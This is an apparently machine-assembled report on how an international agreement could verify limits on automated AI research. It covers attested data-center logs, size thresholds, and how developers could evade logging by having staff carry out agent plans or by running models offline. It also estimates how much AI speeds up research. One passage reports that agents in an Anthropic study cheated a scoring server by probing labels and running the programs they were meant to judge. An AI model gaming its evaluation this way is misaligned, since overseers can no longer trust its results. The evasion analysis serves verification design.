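# Moving automated AI research steps to unlogged people and small offline computers

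## What would an agreement log, and what would it miss?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop better ones. An AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor) can propose a change to the way models learn, write a program to test it, run the test and decide what to try next. AI companies are handing a growing share of this work to agents. Some researchers want an international agreement to ban or slow automated AI research. One way to check compliance would be to keep records of what agents do in data centers. No such agreement is in force, and the drafts discussed here come from research groups, not governments.

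The records would cover large data centers, but a developer could move some of its research elsewhere. It could let its agents write plans on the recorded machines and have people carry them out by hand, or it could run the agents on a laptop or small server that no inspector watches. Either move would hide work from inspectors but slow the research. The gap hardly matters if the slowdown is large, but a small slowdown would seriously weaken an agreement that relies on the records.

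The proposals are motivated by fear of a feedback loop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems that can do AI research might produce systems far more capable than any person within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Readers who think the risk is much lower may still share some of their other concerns, since they also expect very capable AI to upset military deterrence and put large numbers of people out of work.

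One argument for restricting AI research doesn't depend on any view about extinction. If governments limited only computing power, better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 arithmetic operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and inspectors would have to find correspondingly smaller machines. A single invention can reduce the requirement by more than an average year's progress does. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by the same estimate. The proposals therefore cover both chips and restricted research, meaning AI research that an agreement forbids or limits, whoever or whatever carries it out.

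Why governments would sign is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a minor contributor to one of the proposals, offers a scenario with guesses about future leaders' motives. In it, American leaders cannot slow their own companies without giving China an advantage, so they want a limit that binds both countries. Chinese leaders are behind in the race and prefer an enforced tie to losing. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, still wrote of "if and when" an agreement enters into force.

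### A ban and a slower pace

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop the dangerous work outright, in a halt that could last for decades. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ceiling is below what companies had already used. Each country would also outlaw research that advances general AI capabilities or weakens the verification system. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

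The treaty leaves existing models in use, which seriously complicates controlling automated research. Its drafters wanted the halt to come before any AI could automate AI research, because a limit on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists. They concede that controlling what people do with such a model would take more invasive measures. Scher, writing in June 2026, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If so, every major signatory would start with capable research agents already installed, and the ban would depend on checking what people ask those agents to do.

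The other proposal is *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a story in which the US and China strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project says the story is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the account given by *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training runs stop for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under total research transparency, which requires the leading companies to open their algorithms to everyone. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's central promise that the two sides let each other see all the AI research.

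Nearly all AI chips would by then sit in audited data centers that the plan calls whitesites. The two countries would also keep a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together, according to Astral Codex Ten. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research and keep progress closer to its historical pace.

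This difference changes what an inspector would look for. Under the MIRI draft, an agent's plan for a better general training algorithm is by itself evidence of a violation. Under Plan A, once research has resumed, the same plan could be ordinary work, and the violation would be hiding the results or exceeding the common ceiling. Inspectors could use a record of agents' work in either case, but only under the MIRI draft's ban could a single page of it prove a violation.

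### How inspectors would record a data center

An attested log records what runs on monitored computers in a way that lets an outside inspector detect missing or altered entries. Cankaya's draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a design step by step. It assumes that the data center's operator wants to cheat and that the inspector wants to steal the operator's secrets.

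Recording begins with network taps, which copy whatever passes through a cable. Cankaya puts them on the links that carry prompts, replies and files in and out of a group of AI servers. The much faster cables between the chips stay untapped by default, because tapping them is expensive and the numbers they carry mean little on their own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar scheme for every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world.

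The tap sends the inspector hashes of the traffic, not the traffic itself, which contains business secrets and customers' conversations. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same string, changed data almost certainly gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspector keeps the hashes, so if the operator later swaps in an innocent version, the hashes won't match. To protect the operator, a splitter made of fused glass fiber copies the outgoing signal, and the operator checks that the copy contains only the correct hashes. The operator also writes a manifest, an index of which stretch of hashes belongs to which file or reply.

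The inspector can later pick hashes at random and demand the originals, which never leave the site. They go into an isolated set of computers that includes machines each side trusts. Those machines compare the originals with the hashes, then run the same model on the same input to check that the output matches. Software then screens the content to determine whether it was training or ordinary use of a finished model, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the request served a forbidden purpose. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to do some of this screening. Both sides' machines must reach the same verdict before it leaves the building, and a clean verdict reveals little beyond which hashes the inspector checked.

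An operator who cannot produce an original fails the test outright. A re-run that gives a different output calls for an investigation, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya considers this ambiguity a weakness because a cheater who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less to fear.

None of this works if someone can lay a second cable into the room or smuggle in a device. So the design also needs guards to watch the perimeter, who enters and leaves, and which equipment those people touch. Sensors would detect radio or acoustic signals from the servers, and inspectors would take away randomly chosen optical parts for closer examination.

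Inspectors can keep the burden tolerable by checking only a sample of log entries, because someone who cheats repeatedly has to avoid detection in every sample. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of log, includes a worked case in which a simulated device slips one covert training step into each stretch of legitimate work. The chance of catching it is about 46 percent in any one stretch and exceeds 99.7 percent after ten (0.54 to the tenth power is about 0.2 percent). The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes a violation on opening the entry, which is reasonable for a training step but may not be for a page of research advice.

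The complete system exists only as a design, but some of its parts already exist. Fiber splitters are sold commercially. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests in which a single server hashed traffic at the full speed of a 400-gigabit-per-second link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, sizes the firm considers realistic. The server fell behind on the smallest packets. The newest data-center links run four times faster, and Amodo Design calls hashing at that rate difficult with current hardware. Re-running has also been partly demonstrated. Cankaya points to Verde, a system that gets bit-for-bit identical outputs from a language model on several kinds of Nvidia chip.

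The isolated evaluation rooms, the screening software and the procedure for disputed faults are still proposals. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether optical signals stay strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough taps in time, and it calls for first demonstrations. *Fides* cites a status report by Amodo Design that rated most of 17 necessary workstreams as not started or not on track. Even so, Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's verification technology is one to two years from ready, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking compliance with rules on data centers appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the hardware. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the log would miss even if every part worked.

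### The registration threshold

The log covers only the computers that an agreement requires owners to register. Scher and colleagues measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are joined by links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.

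In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to address large training runs spread over many small sites, each below the original limit. In MIRI's simulation, it nearly doubles the cost of such a run and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites.

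Both limits make sense for restricting training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24, or five years at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. Running a finished model takes far less computation. If each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up one byte, a trillion of them fill about 1,000 gigabytes, which is under the memory limit. MIRI set the limits to stop people from building dangerous models on unregistered machines, but an existing AI research assistant can run well below them.

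Negotiators could choose a lower threshold, but any threshold above zero leaves some machines below it, and the smallest are people's own computers. MIRI set the limits so that ordinary individuals would never break them by accident. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and add that trying would be morally undesirable. The threshold also has a practical floor somewhere below 16 H100-equivalents. Scher, drawing on earlier work by Barnett, reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, but knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. A threshold of 8 or 4 would therefore legally entitle inspectors to see machines that they have no reliable way to find.

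### Five steps, and two ways off the log

A team that wants a training method that reaches the same ability with less computation might start with an *idea*, such as that a model learns faster when the hard examples come last. The team then makes a *plan* to test it, which sets out which models to train, at what sizes, against what comparison, and what result would count as success. Next, they write the *code* and run the *experiment* on AI chips. The last step is *interpretation*, which means deciding whether the gain is real and what to try next. Real projects repeat this loop many times, and people often return to the plan within an hour of a bad result.

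A logged agent is an AI system that plans, writes code or runs experiments on computers covered by an attested log. If logged agents do all five research steps, the whole project runs on machines that inspectors can sample. A project can move steps off the log by giving them to unlogged people or running them on small offline computers.

| Step | Logged agents do everything | People carry out a logged plan | A small offline system does the reasoning |
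|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | On the log | On the log | Off the log |
| Plan | On the log | On the log | Off the log |
| Code | On the log | Off the log | Off the log |
| Experiment | On the log | Off the log if small enough | Off the log if small enough |
| Interpretation | On the log | Off the log | Off the log |

In the version where people take over, the agent stops after writing the plan. Unlogged staff, whose reading, thinking, coding and conversations do not appear in any attested log, then write the code, run the experiment on machines below the threshold and interpret the results. Guards at the data center make no difference, because the plan leaves the building as an ordinary reply to a user.

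The plan itself is still on record, however, because the request and the reply both crossed the tap. The inspector holds their hashes, and the operator must produce the text on demand. So this form works only if the plan looks like permitted work or nobody reads it.

Detection depends heavily on whether screening software recognizes restricted plans, as some invented numbers show. If inspectors open one request in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of opening at least one from a project that asks for 1,000 plans, and a more than 99 percent chance if it asks for 5,000. But if the software recognizes only one restricted plan in ten, the chance of detection drops to just under 10 percent for the smaller project and about 39 percent for the larger. Handing the later steps to people also helps a cheater avoid detection, because an agent that only plans makes far fewer requests than one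 that also writes and debugs the code.

An agreement might not require anyone to read the logged text. It could check only that the chips run finished models and don't train new ones, which is probably how Plan A's opening pause would work. A plan for restricted research would pass that check because the text would match its hash, a re-run would reproduce it, and no rule would require inspectors to examine its meaning. Stricter agreements could add that requirement. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including monitoring what AI systems write for signs of restricted research, though many of the others focus on people or training runs. Cankaya's design also lets inspectors return to old records with newer software, so a cheater has to guess what a future reader will notice. A plan that looked harmless in its first year could expose the project in its fourth, provided the operator still has to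 keep the text.

Even if every step were logged and read, someone would still have to decide which work is restricted. Much permitted work looks like restricted work when written down. Someone improving a self-driving car's vision model and someone improving a general-purpose model may both want to waste less computation in training, and a plan for one could work for the other with small changes. The overlap would be even larger under Plan A's open research regime, since most research plans would be legal.

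The other form keeps the plan away from the data center altogether. A small offline system is a laptop, workstation or small server that runs an AI model outside the monitored data centers and below the size threshold. The model would be open-weight, meaning anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. It proposes the ideas, drafts the plans, writes much of the code and reads the results. The machine has no tap, so there are no hashes to challenge, and opening more entries at the data center would not help. Scher observes that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that fit on consumer hardware. The cheater has to do without the strongest models, but none of this work appears in the log.

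The experiment causes trouble for a cheater in both forms. Small tests fit under the threshold, but many ideas that do well in them scale poorly, and Scher notes that researchers need larger runs to pick out the promising ones. For these larger runs, a cheater has to find chips that the other parties don't know about, which means running a covert project, a research program that a state or developer hides from the rest of the agreement. Otherwise, the cheater has to bring the work back to the monitored machines and declare it as something else, in which case the code and the run still go through the taps.

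## How much faster is automated AI research, and why?

A cheater who moves research steps off the log loses some of the speed that AI adds, so the loss depends on how much AI adds. The speed multiplier is how many times faster a research process goes than it would if people did the same work without AI. At a leading AI company in late 2026, the multiplier is probably a little under 2. Some steps do go ten or more times faster, and people quote multipliers much larger than 2, but the companies' models are not improving at anything like that rate.

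### Where the speed comes from

Automated research is faster partly because a company with one capable agent can run many copies of it, all starting with the same skills. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report from the AI company Anthropic, suggest that thousands of copies could in principle fit months of human research into hours. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the thousandth copy probably adds much less than the first. When Wen and colleagues started nine agents without giving each its own direction, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made much less progress than nine agents with different starting points.

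Agents also read and write far faster than people, which helps most when the work consists of searching through logs and trying things out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. Agents can also work around the clock. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works more than four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, apart from any difference in skill.

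The remaining source of speed is quick feedback. An agent that runs its own experiments sees each result as soon as the run ends, often within minutes for a small test, and can change its plan right away. Wen and colleagues gave their agents less freedom in some preliminary runs, which they didn't repeat at full scale. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence (propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run the tests) did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, because they rushed into full training runs when a small test would have exposed a bad assumption. Drawing up a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked much worse, since many ideas that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them. These runs suggest that much of an agent's speed comes from dropping bad ideas early, which is hard to do if it writes a plan and never sees the results.

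### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of agents with people. The research problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a score of 0.23 means about 65 percent and a score of 0.97 means just over 79 percent.

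Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, and all had access to a shared forum for findings and a server that scored their attempts. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

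We can't calculate a speed multiplier from these numbers. Nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it. The agents also started with the researchers' code, so some of the researchers' week of work contributed to the agents' result. The agents also worked far more hours. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. Being able to put in more hours is a real advantage of automation, but it doesn't show that the agents think seven times faster.

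Anthropic acknowledges that the task suited agents unusually well. It had a single score to raise, and Wen and colleagues chose models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Some agents cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels, and others by running the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it caught cheating.

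The later performance of the winning methods matters more to anyone trying to build a better frontier model. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems that the agents had not worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their simple way of extracting the model's judgments caused this. Even if they are right, someone still has to do the follow-up work before five days of rapid progress on a small model helps improve a large one.

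Anthropic has since had Claude train models by itself to improve their results on several public tests of deception and other alignment failures. Those problems are also scored, so we can learn little from them about research where people disagree on what counts as success.

### Why code and opinion polls exaggerate

Anthropic's published figures on its own use of AI vary widely. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from a few percent in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

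The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considered the eightfold increase in code almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Suppose coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher would finish projects twice as fast and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that people are adding code they would previously have left unwritten.

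Some of that extra code is valuable. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher used to see colleagues skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Other code is needlessly long or isn't good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

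People also have to check the extra code, and at Anthropic human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If half the work goes 8 times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.8 times, and making that half 50 times faster raises it only to about 1.96.

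Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. By October, informal emoji polls on the company's Slack gave an average of about 12 times for the best internal model. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at timing themselves. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse.

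Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's output, not the speed of research overall. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and can finish ten quick experiments without any of them succeeding.

### How fast the models are improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their conclusions. METR measured how quickly the company's models were improving, rather than counting code or asking people how productive they felt. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

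According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main analysis found that the score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

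Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its training computation more quickly, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

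Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa adds that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two estimates share a good deal of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

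In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a discussion thread that began in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled because the company was late to get a one-time benefit from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's rate also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, about a year before Anthropic's did. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise finds that an earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with reasoning models.

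This is a serious objection to the 80 percent figure. METR answers that AI became the main cause during 2026, which is plausible given how much the agents improved, but some of the supporting evidence is secret. Another pseudonymous writer, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. When Mythos was new, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

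### OpenAI's sevenfold figure

OpenAI has published data that show a much larger acceleration. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

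That doesn't mean AI has made OpenAI's research seven times faster, because a larger training run lowers the loss even without new ideas. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing capacity at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but it would explain the timing even if AI agents hadn't helped.

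The old rate was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they were almost three years apart. In that period OpenAI was improving its models mainly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Comparing a good year for pretraining with several bad ones gives a large ratio, whatever caused the improvement.

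Two indexes of general capability don't show the break from trend seen in OpenAI's loss figures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on this mismatch. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output to reach an answer. Agents may well have contributed to OpenAI's recent gains, but we can't tell how much from the loss data.

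### Where agents still need people

Benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, which many research tasks lack. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees the main gap as research taste, the ability to pick the right problems and spot dead ends early. The company thinks it is unclear whether today's training methods could ever produce it. However, most progress between breakthroughs is incremental, and Claude already handles that kind of work well. The nine agents' success also led Anthropic to suggest that many cheap attempts might make up for poor taste. That works best when the good attempts can be identified by a score, as they were in the agents' task.

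The recent gains may also be narrower than they appear in the combined indexes. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the measures it examined, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such tight conditions. If so, part of the speed-up on other measures comes from training for particular kinds of task, and it may not carry over to different kinds of research.

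### A range for today, and why it may rise

If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimates, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. Applying the same calculation to METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a defensible range of about 1.2 to 2.6 for a leading company in late 2026, with the most likely value a little under 2. The comparison period already included some help from AI, which would push the true multiplier up slightly. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, the true multiplier is near the bottom of the range.

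The speedup may soon grow. The length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. The Decoder cites Anthropic's examples of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents are also getting better at using scarce chips efficiently. In an Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster.

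Judgment is improving more slowly. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a poor next step, and Mythos Preview suggested a better one in 64 percent of them, up from 51 percent for a model six months older. This suggests that a model could catch some of researchers' mistakes, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong.

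In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by July.

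Under Amdahl's law, the work people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. The multiplier is low today for this reason, but it would climb steeply as people do less of the work. If human work still takes half of the original time and everything else is almost instantaneous, research goes twice as fast. If human work shrinks to a tenth of the original time, research goes ten times as fast, unless experiments have to wait for chips. A cheater who gave up AI altogether would fall to about half the AI-assisted speed in the first case and a tenth in the second.

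## How much speed is left when people carry out an AI's plans?

A developer whose staff carry out a logged agent's plans keeps the agent's ideas but loses its help with code, experiments and interpretation. The speed that remains depends mostly on how long people take to test an idea and how often ideas turn out to be wrong. One experiment comes close to measuring both.

### An experiment with 43 researchers

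Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas written by other people or an AI. Participants chose their preferred topics from seven in natural language processing, and each received a random idea from one of those topics. Nineteen got an idea from a human expert and 24 got one from an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but none of the 43 knew which kind they had. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. The pay was $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and the code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

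The work took an average of 103 hours per idea, or about two and a half weeks full-time. Human ideas took 112.6 hours and AI ideas 93.7, a difference that Si and colleagues attribute to the small sample. The participants had published about 15 papers each on average, so inexperience doesn't explain the hours.

Reviewers in an earlier study scored written versions of the same ideas, so we can compare the scores before and after someone tried them. Scores are out of 10.

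| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before people carried them out, and lower on all four afterward. The drop in scores was significantly larger for the AI's ideas. But if each project counts once, none of the differences between the final scores is statistically significant, so it's safer to conclude that the AI's lead disappeared than that its ideas ended up worse.

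A cheater deciding which plans to give to staff would have only something like the scores on paper to go by, and in most cases those scores only weakly predicted the later ones. Among the AI's ideas, the ones that reviewers found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting after somebody had tried them. A team therefore can't easily avoid the 100 hours by reading many plans and testing the few that look best.

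### Why the AI's ideas lost more

Participants could change the details of an experiment but not the method it was meant to test. They made about three changes per project, regardless of who wrote the idea. They usually switched to a more suitable dataset, a newer model or a better measure of success.

The AI was worse than people at judging what a small team could do in three months. Six of its 24 ideas called for human evaluation, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. One AI proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. A later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. But these six projects explain only a little of the drop, since the AI's ideas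 still lost significantly more than the human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded those projects.

Most of the drop seems to come from reviewers having more to judge once the projects were finished. Many reviewers who read an untested idea assumed it would work and scored it accordingly. Reviewers of the finished projects saw the results, which were often disappointing. One AI-written method, for example, did little better than a simple prompt asking the model to show empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier work and heavy computing requirements, problems that hardly anyone had mentioned when reviewing the untested ideas.

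Under an agreement, a cheater who takes one plan from a logged agent and never goes back to it would be in much the same position as this study's participants, who were not allowed to change the method. But real staff could repair a failing method or drop it after a day, so 103 hours is probably too high an estimate of the time they would spend on a bad idea, and the final scores are probably too low for ideas that needed only a small repair.

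The study also covered only prompting techniques, which are ways of wording or ordering requests to a finished model. It included no projects on better ways to train a model, the kind of research that would be most important for an agreement to restrict. Training research needs more chips and different skills, and nobody has measured how many hours people would spend carrying out an AI's ideas for it.

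### Do newer models write better plans?

The AI's ideas in this trial date from 2024, so they were about two years old when Si and colleagues presented *The Ideation-Execution Gap* at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Models had improved enormously by then. There seems to be no newer trial in which people carried out an AI's research ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), a July paper about polishing AI-written proposals, still uses the 2025 trial as its main evidence that good-looking ideas can fail in practice. It does not claim that its polished proposals would lead to better finished research.

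A comparison from November suggests the weakness hasn't gone away. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with papers by human researchers, and the proposals trail by 11 points in overall rating. The shortfall is mainly in execution, where proposals trail by 8 points if they resemble something people also worked on and by 15 if they have no human counterpart. So a model's most unusual ideas, which a cheater might value most, also look the hardest to carry out well.

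This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Researchers test their ideas before publishing and can drop the ones that fail, so a researcher's first proposal would probably do worse than the finished papers too. The trial with 43 researchers is older, but it tested both kinds of idea in the same way.

AI-written ideas can fare better when an AI also carries them out. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, tests it and writes the paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading conference, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned. The result is modest, since only one of the three papers succeeded and the workshop is easier to get into than the main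 conference, but no person had to spend 100 hours on each paper.

### Eight hundred ideas in ten rounds

The group that ran the human trial has also automated the work its 43 participants did. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a batch of ideas in plain language and a model turns each idea into changes to an existing program. Other software finds available chips, runs the programs and returns the scores. The first model then combines ideas that worked and proposes some new ones for the next round.

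Si and colleagues tried this on two problems. The first was to make a language model with 124 million parameters learn faster during pretraining. Each round had 80 ideas, and each idea got a 25-minute training run on eight chips. The second was to make a model with 1.5 billion parameters better at mathematics through post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model that can already predict text. Each round had 50 ideas. Over ten rounds, that comes to 800 ideas for pretraining and 500 for post-training.

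In a first test of 50 ideas for each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result from 90 percent of its own pretraining ideas and 84 percent of its post-training ideas. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude's ideas, the rates fell to 78 and 42 percent. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than Claude did, so it may have been worse at this kind of coding. But a model may also leave out of its plan details it would fill in itself, so anyone else who carries out the plan has to guess them.

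The post-training search raised the small model's accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The best student in a Stanford class that had competed on the same problem reached 68.8 percent. The pretraining search cut the time needed to reach a target score from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, which was still much slower than the best human entry on the task's public leaderboard in December 2025, at 2.1 minutes. The leaderboard had been running since 2024, so people had much longer to work on the task than the AI did.

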